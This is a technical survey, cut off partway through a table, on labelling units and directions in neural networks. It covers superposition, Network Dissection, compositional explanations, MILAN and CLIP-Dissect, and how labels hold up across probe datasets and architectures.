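# Reusing feature maps and activations to dissect neural networks across datasets and architectures

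## Feature maps, activations and what it means to reuse them

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. The first array is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. The last is the output, such as a list of probabilities over a thousand object names. The arrays in between form the network's intermediate representation of the input, and the numbers in them are called activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights that the layers multiply them by stay fixed once training ends.

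Training determines what a network's intermediate numbers represent, so researchers who want to dissect a trained network look for parts of the representation that track something a person can name, such as a curve, a dog's snout or a mention of Martin Luther King. This work is slow, and a large language model can have more than a million candidate parts. Researchers would save a great deal of labour if they could reuse a labelled part on other images or texts, in a retrained version of the network, or in a different network.

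### An image in a convolutional layer

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, is tiny by present standards and easy to follow. A colour photograph enters it as an array of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers: height, width, and the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The first convolutional layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 11 × 11 × 3, which the layer slides across the photograph in steps of four pixels. At each stop the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. (That last step is the rectifier, or ReLU.) For filter k at position (i, j):

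Aₖ(i, j) = max(0, wₖ · patch(i, j) + bₖ)

A filter whose weights run from dark to light produces large numbers where the photograph has an edge of that kind and small numbers or zeros elsewhere. The 55 × 55 grid of numbers from one filter is a feature map, and the filter's slot in the output is a channel. The first layer's 96 channels form a 55 × 55 × 96 array, which the next layer processes much as the first processed the photograph. AlexNet has five such layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 channels, and the grid shrinks to 13 × 13 by the fifth.

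The receptive field of an activation is the part of the photograph that can affect it. In the first layer, this is an 11 × 11 patch. Stacking layers widens the field. Two layers of 3 × 3 filters give a 5 × 5 field, three give 7 × 7, and steps of more than one pixel make it grow faster. An activation in the fifth layer depends on a large part of the photograph but still corresponds to one position on the grid. Because a channel applies the same filter at every position, it detects the same pattern everywhere, so researchers treat the whole channel as the unit rather than a single cell of its map.

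### A sentence in a transformer

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, so a ten-token sentence becomes a 10 × 768 array. The array then goes through twelve blocks. Each block adds its output to the array and passes on the sum, and this running total is called the residual stream.

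A block has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. The 3,072 numbers in the middle are the activations of the MLP's neurons. For the ten-token sentence they fill a 10 × 3,072 array in every block, and the model has 36,864 neurons in all. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron's effect as its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, with the product added to the residual stream. A neuron therefore has an input side (what makes it fire) and an output side (what it adds), and the two may suggest different labels.

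Transformers process images in the same way, after dividing them into patches. A common vision transformer splits a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into 196 square patches and treats each as a token. A neuron's 196 activations, arranged in a 14 × 14 grid, closely resemble a feature map, which makes it easier to compare transformers with convolutional networks.

### Units, directions and dictionary features

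The representation at one position in one layer is a vector h. The simplest part to pick out is a single coordinate, called a unit, which is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a transformer. Units require no search because the architecture defines them.

A concept direction is a vector v in the same space, and its reading is the dot product v · h. Researchers usually fit v to labelled examples. The crudest method subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" to get a gender direction. A dictionary feature needs no labels. It comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rebuild h from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry has its own direction and its own activation on each input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that most current tools use learned features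 or directions, and few use neurons.

A single coordinate of an activation vector may not mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why. In word embeddings and the residual stream, you can multiply the vectors by an invertible matrix M and build M⁻¹ into the weights that come next, and the model will compute exactly what it did before with entirely different coordinates. The axes of these spaces are therefore not special. A function such as ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. The paper calls the result a privileged basis. Convolutional channels and MLP neurons have one, so their features are more likely to line up with the axes, though they don't have to.

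In image networks, many units line up with concepts that people recognize. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, labelled units by how well their strongest activations overlapped with regions that people had marked in images. They then rotated a trained representation at random and scored it again. Rotation could destroy the interpretability of the units without affecting how well the representation could be used to distinguish classes. The network's own axes, which correspond to individual units, were therefore more meaningful than typical directions in the same space.

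### Three features in two dimensions

Many units, however, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions.

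A small case shows how that is possible. Let the features be a dog's snout, a car wheel and a printed letter, with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let the layer have two units. Give each feature a direction, with the three directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer stores h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. The raw reading of feature i is wᵢ · h, and a rectifier replaces negative readings with zero. If only the snout is present, at strength 1, then h = (1, 0) and the raw readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The rectifier removes the two false readings, so recovery is perfect. If snout and wheel are both present at strength 1, their readings are each 1/2 instead of 1. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel, so h is zero and none of them can be recovered.

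The first unit's activation is x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2, and the second's is (√3/2)(x₂ − x₃). Neither unit corresponds to a single feature, although each feature has its own direction.

This trade-off is worthwhile only when features are rare. If each of three features appears independently in 5% of inputs, about 14% of inputs contain at least one feature and 0.7% contain two or more, so collisions affect roughly one in twenty of the inputs that contain any. If each feature appears in half of all inputs, that share rises to over half.

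Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements in training without being designed to. They trained small networks to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. With dense features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Versions without the rectifier never stored more features than they had dimensions. Three features in two dimensions can form a triangle, or one can have an axis to itself while the other two take opposite ends of the second axis. Which arrangement the network learns depends on how rare and how important each feature is.

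For reuse, it matters whether polysemantic neurons group the same features in every model. Elhage and colleagues studied this question and found that correlations shape the grouping. Features that never occur together tended to take opposite directions, while features that occur together tended towards right angles. The grouping is therefore not random, but gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, often stopped short of the best arrangement. Two networks might well hold the same features and have no matching units. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is unclear how far these findings apply to large networks, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that most work on superposition has assumed rare, uncorrelated features.

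Polysemantic units do not prove superposition. If two features lie at right angles in a two-dimensional space and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features. There are still as many dimensions as features, so this is not superposition, and rotating the features back undoes the mixing. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with two others.

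In the autumn of 2026, Cammarata challenged the whole explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis. It argues that superposition was the wrong account of InceptionV1, the image classifier behind much of the early evidence. After ordinary changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, but acknowledges that the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

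Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model on each pass, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token than smaller ones (21.5% against 37.9%), but a far larger number (about 286,000 against 14,000).

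None of these counts is enough to determine what a neuron means, because a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand can still fire on two unrelated kinds of token. Shone and Dunlap's Part 1 gives more direct evidence about meaning because it examines what neurons output. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the Gospel of John, but it adds the token "John" in both cases.

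### Grounds for expecting reuse

Layers build complicated patterns out of simple ones, and the simple ones are not specific to any task. When Zhou and colleagues had people check the labels of AlexNet's units, 36 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer detected colours and two detected objects. In the fifth layer, 12 of 194 detected colours and 114 detected objects. Detecting colours and edges helps with both naming birds and telling kitchens from bakeries. Photographs also share statistics however they are labelled, which is another reason to expect networks trained for different tasks to learn similar detectors.

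Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They call the definition slightly circular. This is a more serious problem for studying reuse, because the definition assumes much of what such a study is trying to find out.

Early practical evidence came from *DeCAF*, in which Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a network of AlexNet's design on ImageNet, froze its weights, and used activations from its late layers to describe images from other collections. They trained only a simple linear classifier on top. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, this reached 86.9% with 30 training images per class, against 84.3% for the best earlier method. On SUN-397, a set of scene photographs, it reached 40.94% against 38.0%. The largest gain came when the camera and setting changed between training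 and testing. A classifier trained only on Amazon product photographs and tested on webcam pictures scored 52% with the frozen activations and 11% with a standard hand-designed descriptor. On Caltech-101, the same network with random weights did about as well as traditional hand-designed features, so some of the success came from the architecture, before any learning.

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, repeated the exercise on a wider range of tasks with OverFeat, another network trained on ImageNet. They took 4,096 activations from its first fully connected layer and again trained only a linear classifier. The scores below are percentages and measure either accuracy or average precision, depending on the task.

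| Task | Frozen activations | With cropped and rotated copies | Best rival without a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Pascal VOC 2007) | 73.9 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Indoor scenes (MIT-67) | 58.4 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| Bird species | 53.3 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| Flower species | 74.7 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Attributes of people | 70.8 | 73.0 | 69.9 |

The plain activations did worse than the best competing method on three of the five tasks, and they won all five only with the extra copies. In image retrieval, the frozen activations, even with further processing, trailed the best specialised methods on Oxford buildings (68.0 against 81.7) and on sculptures (42.3 against 45.4). Still, specialists had tuned the competing systems for years, and a network trained for a different task came close to them or beat them.

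However, the classifier reused the whole layer. It learned new weights for all 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier of this kind would make the same predictions if it were trained on a rotated version of them. Its success therefore doesn't show whether any of the individual units are meaningful.

### Four changes

Suppose someone has labelled channel 112 in AlexNet's fifth layer a dog detector. The label might have to survive four quite different things.

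The mildest change is a new probe dataset, the set of images run through the trained network to find or label its units. The weights stay the same, so channel 112 computes exactly what it did before, and only its label may need to change. If the first probe images contained dogs but no bears or fur coats, a channel labeled "dog" may turn out to respond to fur.

Further training on other data changes the weights, but channel 112 can still be traced back to the original network, so one can ask whether it still detects dogs. If it does, the detector may be useful for the new task, or the training may have been too short or its updates too small to disrupt it.

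Channel 112 in one training run need not correspond to channel 112 in a run with another random seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Swapping two channels, together with the weights that connect them to the next layer, doesn't change the function the network computes. Finding a channel's counterpart therefore requires searching all 256 channels of the other network, and a counterpart may not exist if superposition has distributed the features differently across channels.

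When the other network has a different architecture, its layers no longer correspond to AlexNet's, its grids differ in size, and it may have tokens where AlexNet has a feature map. The two networks can then be compared only by how their parts respond to the same inputs.

Each of these changes needs its own evidence. A label that holds up on ten probe datasets has still been tested on only one set of weights, so the result is not evidence about a second training run. Two runs may contain closely matching units that both get the wrong label because the researcher used the same narrow set of probe images for each. Comparing AlexNet with a vision transformer changes the seed as well as the architecture, and often the training data too, so if a researcher fails to find the dog detector in the transformer, the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

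## Labelling a unit with a concept

A person could label channel 112 by looking at the photographs that activate it most and noting what they have in common. This is practical for a few dozen channels but not for the thousands in a modern network. Network Dissection, the method that Zhou and colleagues applied to AlexNet, automates this by treating every channel as a crude image segmenter and scoring how well it matches regions that people have outlined.

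### Network Dissection step by step

The outlines come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which merges five older collections of annotated images. Its 1,197 classes cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Annotators outlined most of these down to the pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. Labels can overlap, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

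For a unit k, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pass every Broden image x through the finished network and record the unit's feature map, Aₖ(x).
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and find the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of them exceed. Each unit gets its own threshold, so a unit whose activations are small overall is at no disadvantage.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels by blending their neighbours.
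4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ. This gives a binary mask, Mₖ(x).
5. For every concept c, with annotated region L_c(x), compute the intersection over union, summing over images:

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

The sums include only images labelled for the concept's category, such as material. Otherwise a wood detector would score lower for firing on wood in a photograph whose materials nobody had annotated. Zhou and colleagues score a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects, so ten units that detect dogs add one to the count.

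Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels across the dataset, the "dog" regions cover 12,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both. The union is 10,000 + 12,000 − 2,000 = 20,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.10. The unit qualifies as a dog detector by a wide margin, since an overlap of 847 pixels would have been enough, but 80% of its mask lies outside the dog regions and it misses 83% of the dog pixels. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because each cell of a 13 × 13 feature map covers a block of the photograph about 17 pixels wide.

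The fixed 0.5% threshold also limits which concepts can pass. If a concept fills more than about an eighth of all pixels, a mask covering 0.5% of them can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if every marked pixel belongs to the concept. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so the most common colours may well be over that limit. A unit that consistently tracks something absent from Broden will also score badly. Zhou and colleagues report that moving the 0.04 cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. The cut-off is best read as a convention for comparing networks, and passing it is weak evidence that a particular unit has one meaning.

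### How people judged the labels

Zhou and colleagues compared the automatic labels with descriptions that crowd workers had written after seeing the image patches that most strongly activated each AlexNet unit. They kept only the units whose written description other raters accepted as valid. Raters then saw fifteen images with the relevant patches highlighted, along with either the written description or the automatic label, and voted on whether it described most of the patches. The raters didn't know which kind they were judging.

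| AlexNet layer | Units with a valid human description | Votes accepting the human label | Votes accepting the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are much better in the last layer than in the first, but they are worse than the human labels in every layer. The texture labels were especially poor. At conv5, raters accepted 39% of them, compared with 75% of the object labels. Sometimes the automatic and human labels describe the same pattern at different levels, as with a conv4 unit that the algorithm labelled "crosswalk" and a person labelled "horizontal lines". The percentages exclude units that nobody could describe, which are about a quarter of those in conv5.

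Zhou and colleagues counted the unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of five architectures and found the most in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This count favours wide layers, which have more chances to match a concept. When the researchers tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units and removed the fully connected layers above it, they found many more unique detectors at almost the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. VGG has the most unique detectors per unit. So although ResNet's last layer covers the widest range of concepts, a channel picked at random from it isn't necessarily easier to interpret than one from VGG.

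### The rotation test

Zhou and colleagues quote earlier research that found no difference between single high-level units and random combinations of them. The rotation experiment contradicted this finding by showing that a network's own axes differ from typical directions.

Zhou and colleagues began with the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. They drew a random rotation matrix Q, replaced the vector h of 256 activations at each position with Qh, and ran Network Dissection again. Each unit in the rotated layer was a mixture of all 256 original units, and the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations reduced the count by less, and the count fell as the angle grew. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count dropped in both.

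The rotation destroys no information, because the upper layers can undo it by multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network could learn to adapt to the rotation on its own. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, froze it up to the pooling step after conv5, and retrained the three layers above from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original frozen representation and to 51.7% with the rotated one.

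What a layer can compute does not determine which of its units are interpretable. Two networks can have the same accuracy, or even compute the same function, while one has five times as many concept detectors as the other.

Ordinary training choices may have a similar effect. An AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, was slightly more accurate than the standard version (50.5% against 50.0%) but had far fewer detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. This explanation must be incomplete, since ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalization and top the architecture ranking.

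Looking only at the images that most activate a direction can make almost any direction seem meaningful. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked as consistent as those for a real unit. The rotated direction scored lower only when the researchers measured overlap across the whole dataset.

### Formulas instead of single words

Network Dissection labels each unit with one concept, but describing a unit's behaviour may take several. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaces the single concept with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Each concept is a set of pixels, so the formula also defines a set of pixels, and the IoU can be computed as before.

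There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search that starts with the ten best single concepts. It extends each with every other concept through AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results and repeats. They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with a single concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

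A one-word label can miss part of what a unit detects. The best single concept for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, which would make it a bullring detector under Zhou and colleagues' rule. A ten-concept formula that adds pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and excludes football fields, scores 0.17. The unit detects sports grounds, so it would be unreliable as a bullring detector.

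However, part of the rise in IoU comes from allowing longer formulas, because a search that allows up to ten concepts also includes every single-concept label. Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included unrelated concepts. Some of the meaningful formulas look like nonsense at first. For example, the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

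They also found that units that are easy to describe don't always accompany accurate predictions. In the image network, predictions tended to be more accurate when units with high IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31). In a text model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, predictions tended to be less accurate when such units were active (a correlation of −0.60). The text model's easiest units to describe had learned shortcuts, such as treating "sleeping" or "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

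Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards candidates early and can't go back to them. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU under the same restrictions on how formulas grow. With Broden's overlapping labels, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The optimal formulas scored only slightly higher. For the ResNet units where the formulas differed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

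The optimal search can change a formula's meaning more than its score. One unit had the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that it doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room, so it can't support that claim. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU. When formulas tie or nearly tie, the data provide no basis for choosing which one to carry over to a new dataset.

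### Below the strongest activations

Both methods use only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, although later layers receive all of them. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and searched for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range. Five searches per unit would have been very slow, so they also devised a way to estimate a formula's IoU before computing it, which cut the time for one search from over an hour to under two minutes.

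In a ResNet-18, the lowest range had an uninformative label for 93% of the units sampled, typically a string of common colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". The researchers got the same labels from untrained networks, which shows that the search returns them when activations are unrelated to any concept. The second range had such labels for 37% of units, and the top three ranges had them for almost none. Between the extremes, many units became more specific as activation rose. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly particular settings.

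These results also show that an IoU means little by itself, because it is comparable only between masks of similar size. The average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest activation range and 0.09 in the highest, so the least informative labels had the best scores. Weak activations and common colours both cover large areas, and two large areas overlap a good deal by chance.

La Rosa and colleagues also read the labels of 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic across the full range of activations, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among the strongest activations. Unit 368, for example, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as having one meaning only if its labels were related across all five activation ranges. They also warn that the judgement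 is subjective. Even so, a label based on the strongest activations may be a poor guide to what a unit does when it activates less strongly.

### Doing without hand-drawn outlines

All the methods so far need images in which someone has outlined every concept of interest. A segmentation model can draw the outlines instead. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses one that accepts any list of words, so the user can choose the concepts. On a scene dataset that had human outlines, the average IoU in the highest activation range was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones.

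The labels agreed less well. In that range, the two sets of outlines led to the same concepts only 56% of the time, even though the units, images and list of concepts were identical. Many of the differences were trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". But since two careful annotations of the same images can give the same unit different labels, two networks whose labels differ may still have the same units.

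La Rosa and Gilpin also labelled a network that classifies bird species, for which no suitable outlines existed. They compared their method with one whose segmenter has a fixed vocabulary, and asked 100 people to rate the labels from 1 to 5. The fixed vocabulary produced labels such as "bird" and "animal", which are correct for every bird photograph and so don't help distinguish species. People rated these labels higher than those from La Rosa and Gilpin's method for matching the highlighted areas (3.83 against 3.32), but much lower for relevance to the task (2.59 against 4.30).

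MILAN, which stands for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons", avoids concept lists altogether and writes a phrase. To build it, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected the fifteen images that most activated each of about 20,000 units, from seven vision models, and highlighted the active regions. Three people described what each set had in common. The researchers trained a captioning model on these descriptions to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d to a set of regions E. A second model estimates p(d), the probability of that description for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 candidate phrases and picks the one with the highest score:

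score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that would suit many units. In an invented example, a unit fires on grass near animals. "Animals" has a probability of 0.10 given the regions and 0.05 in general, so it scores −1.70. "Grass near animals" has a probability of 0.05 given the regions but 0.001 in general, so it scores higher, at −1.61.

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks held out of its training, scoring how similar its phrases were to human ones. On an ImageNet-trained ResNet it scored 0.35, against 0.25 for a version of Network Dissection and 0.01 for compositional formulas. The comparison with formulas is hardly fair, because a logical formula is bound to look unlike a human sentence. When they trained MILAN only on convolutional networks and tested it on a vision transformer, it scored 0.34, within its range on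 new units from networks used in its training. They call these experiments a sanity check and don't offer them as direct evidence that the descriptions are reliable. MILAN mislabelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a unit for dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

### How CLIP-Dissect computes a label

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for human descriptions as well. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and the two encoders produce similar vectors for an image and a sentence that match. CLIP-Dissect needs a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words, usually the 20,000 most common in English.

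It first computes the dot product of every image vector with every word vector, producing a table P in which the entry for image x and word t is high if CLIP matches them. It then runs the same images through the network under study and averages each unit's feature map to get one number per image. Finally, it finds the word whose column in P best fits the unit's activations.

The obvious choice is cosine similarity between the two columns of numbers, but it works badly. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the unit. Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, starts by turning each row of P into probabilities with a softmax, which makes the entries positive and makes them add up to one:

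p(t | x) = exp(10 P(x, t)) / Σᵤ exp(10 P(x, u))

Each image also gets a weight s(x), the assumed probability that it is a true example of what the unit detects. The weight is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, falls steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. The score of word t for the unit is

score(t) = Σₓ log[1 + s(x)(p(t | x) − 1)] − log p(t)

An image with zero weight contributes log 1 = 0, so only the top hundred count. If CLIP gives the word a probability of 0.5 on the top image, that image contributes log 0.501, or about −0.69. If CLIP gives the word almost no probability, the top image contributes log 0.002, or about −6.2, and the hundredth would contribute log 0.03, or about −3.5. One stray image therefore lowers a good word's score but can't rule the word out. Without the soft weights, a probability near zero on a single image would drive the score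 towards minus infinity.

The last term has the same purpose as in MILAN. CLIP-Dissect estimates p(t) by averaging the word's fit over all units in the layer, so a word that fits every unit does not get a higher score for fitting this one.

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where the right label for each unit is the name of its class. With the thousand class names as candidates and ImageNet's validation images as probes, it labelled 95.0% of units correctly using SoftWPMI and 15.9% using cosine similarity. On the final layer of a scene classifier, with Broden's images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% of units correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection used the outlines. CLIP-Dissect was also more than sixty times faster.

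The final layer is the easiest to label because training forces its units to match class names. For hidden layers, crowd workers rated how well CLIP-Dissect's labels matched the ten images that activated each unit most, and the labels averaged 3.57 out of 5. Randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, so the labels carry information, but the raters were lenient. Averaging each feature map also discards where the unit fired. In early layers, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes, and it missed that another unit responds to white backgrounds.

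### Tests on vision transformers

CLIP-Dissect needs only one number per unit and image, so it works on transformers without modification. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (*From Colors to Classes*, 2025) applied it to four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. In each of the twelve blocks, they labelled 768 units and discarded those whose similarity score was below the layer's average, which left a little over 300. Colours were the largest group of labels in the first layer of every model but were almost absent from the last, where objects, plants and animals dominated. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and late layers had about twice as many. In one model, 19 first-layer units were labelled "green". A ResNet-50 showed the same progression, with more textures in the middle layers.

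CLIP-Dissect tends to give early units labels that are too high-level, like "zebra" for stripes. That bias works against the trend that Dorszewski and colleagues found, which makes the trend more believable. But their cut-off keeps a similar number of units in every layer by design, so it can't show whether some layers are more readable than others, and they didn't have anyone check the individual labels. The 768 units are also the outputs of each block's MLP, which go straight into the residual stream, and as Elhage and colleagues argued, the axes of that space have no built-in reason to line up with concepts. A rotation test on these outputs would show whether random directions can be labelled as well as the units.

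Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) provide the most informative test of individual labels in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They object that earlier studies showed raters only the images that activate a unit most. A label can fit all of those images and still describe the unit poorly, because the unit may not respond to many other images that fit the label. They instead estimated the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across the whole ImageNet validation set. Having people annotate every image would have cost about $108,000, but they reduced this to $720 by concentrating on the most informative images and correcting statistically for that choice.

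They compared five methods on 100 units from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 MLP neurons from the last layer of a vision transformer, ViT-B-16. The methods were CLIP-Dissect; INVERT, which picks the dataset class that best separates high from low activations; Describe-and-Dissect, which uses language models to write the description; MAIA, a language-model agent that can edit images to test its hypotheses; and Linear Explanations, which fits concepts to a unit's entire range of activations. The table gives the average correlations from the human ratings.

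| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

Linear Explanations came first on both networks. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect on the transformer is small given standard errors of 0.016 to 0.018. The lead grows when the researchers combine the ratings with predictions from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, but Linear Explanations gets its own concept labels from SigLIP, which may bias that comparison in its favour. The elaborate methods based on language models did no better than the simple ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to descriptions that fit the most strongly activating images too closely.

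All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in a unit's activation, and even the best figure with SigLIP's help, 0.238 on the transformer, accounts for less than 6%. A one-word label can therefore fit a unit's strongest responses and still predict very little of its activation over a whole dataset. Noise partly explains the low correlations, since raters got about 13% of their judgements wrong. A single yes-or-no concept also can't capture differences in strength. Allowing Linear Explanations to combine several concepts raised its score on the transformer from 0.30 to 0.35 in an automatic version of the test.

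The older methods did worst on the transformer. In the automatic test, Network Dissection fell from 0.124 on the ResNet to 0.034, and MILAN from 0.092 to 0.019, while CLIP-Dissect barely changed (0.190 and 0.185). In the last layer of this transformer, only one token affects the prediction, an extra one that belongs to no part of the image, so each neuron has a single relevant activation. The researchers had to copy that number across the whole image, which left Network Dissection with masks that covered either everything or nothing. They acknowledge that the method wasn't designed for this. Broden also lacks many of the animal species that an ImageNet model must distinguish. The low score therefore doesn't show that Network Dissection fails on transformers in general, and the comparison might come out differently in earlier layers, where the activations of 196 patches form a grid.

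Some newer work labels other parts of a transformer. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether vision-language models write better labels when their prompts include contrastive examples. It labels ordinary channels in its two ResNets, but for CLIP models it labels the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream.

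## What changes when the probe dataset changes

One can measure how much a unit's label depends on the probe images by changing only the probe dataset. If the label changes, the cause must be the new images or their annotations.

### One network and two sets of photographs

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) ran this test on a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into the 365 scene classes of Places365. It applied Network Dissection to the network twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, which are both part of Broden. ADE20k has 19,733 images, mostly of whole scenes. Pascal has 10,103, centred on objects such as animals and vehicles.

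In the network's last layer, 123 units passed the IoU threshold of 0.04 on both datasets. About half of these units got very different labels from the two datasets. The count is 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix, which lists them. The list includes some mild changes, such as "car" to "bus", so the count depends on how different two labels have to be.

| Unit | Label with ADE20k | Label with Pascal | IoU with ADE20k | IoU with Pascal |
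|---|---|---|---|---|
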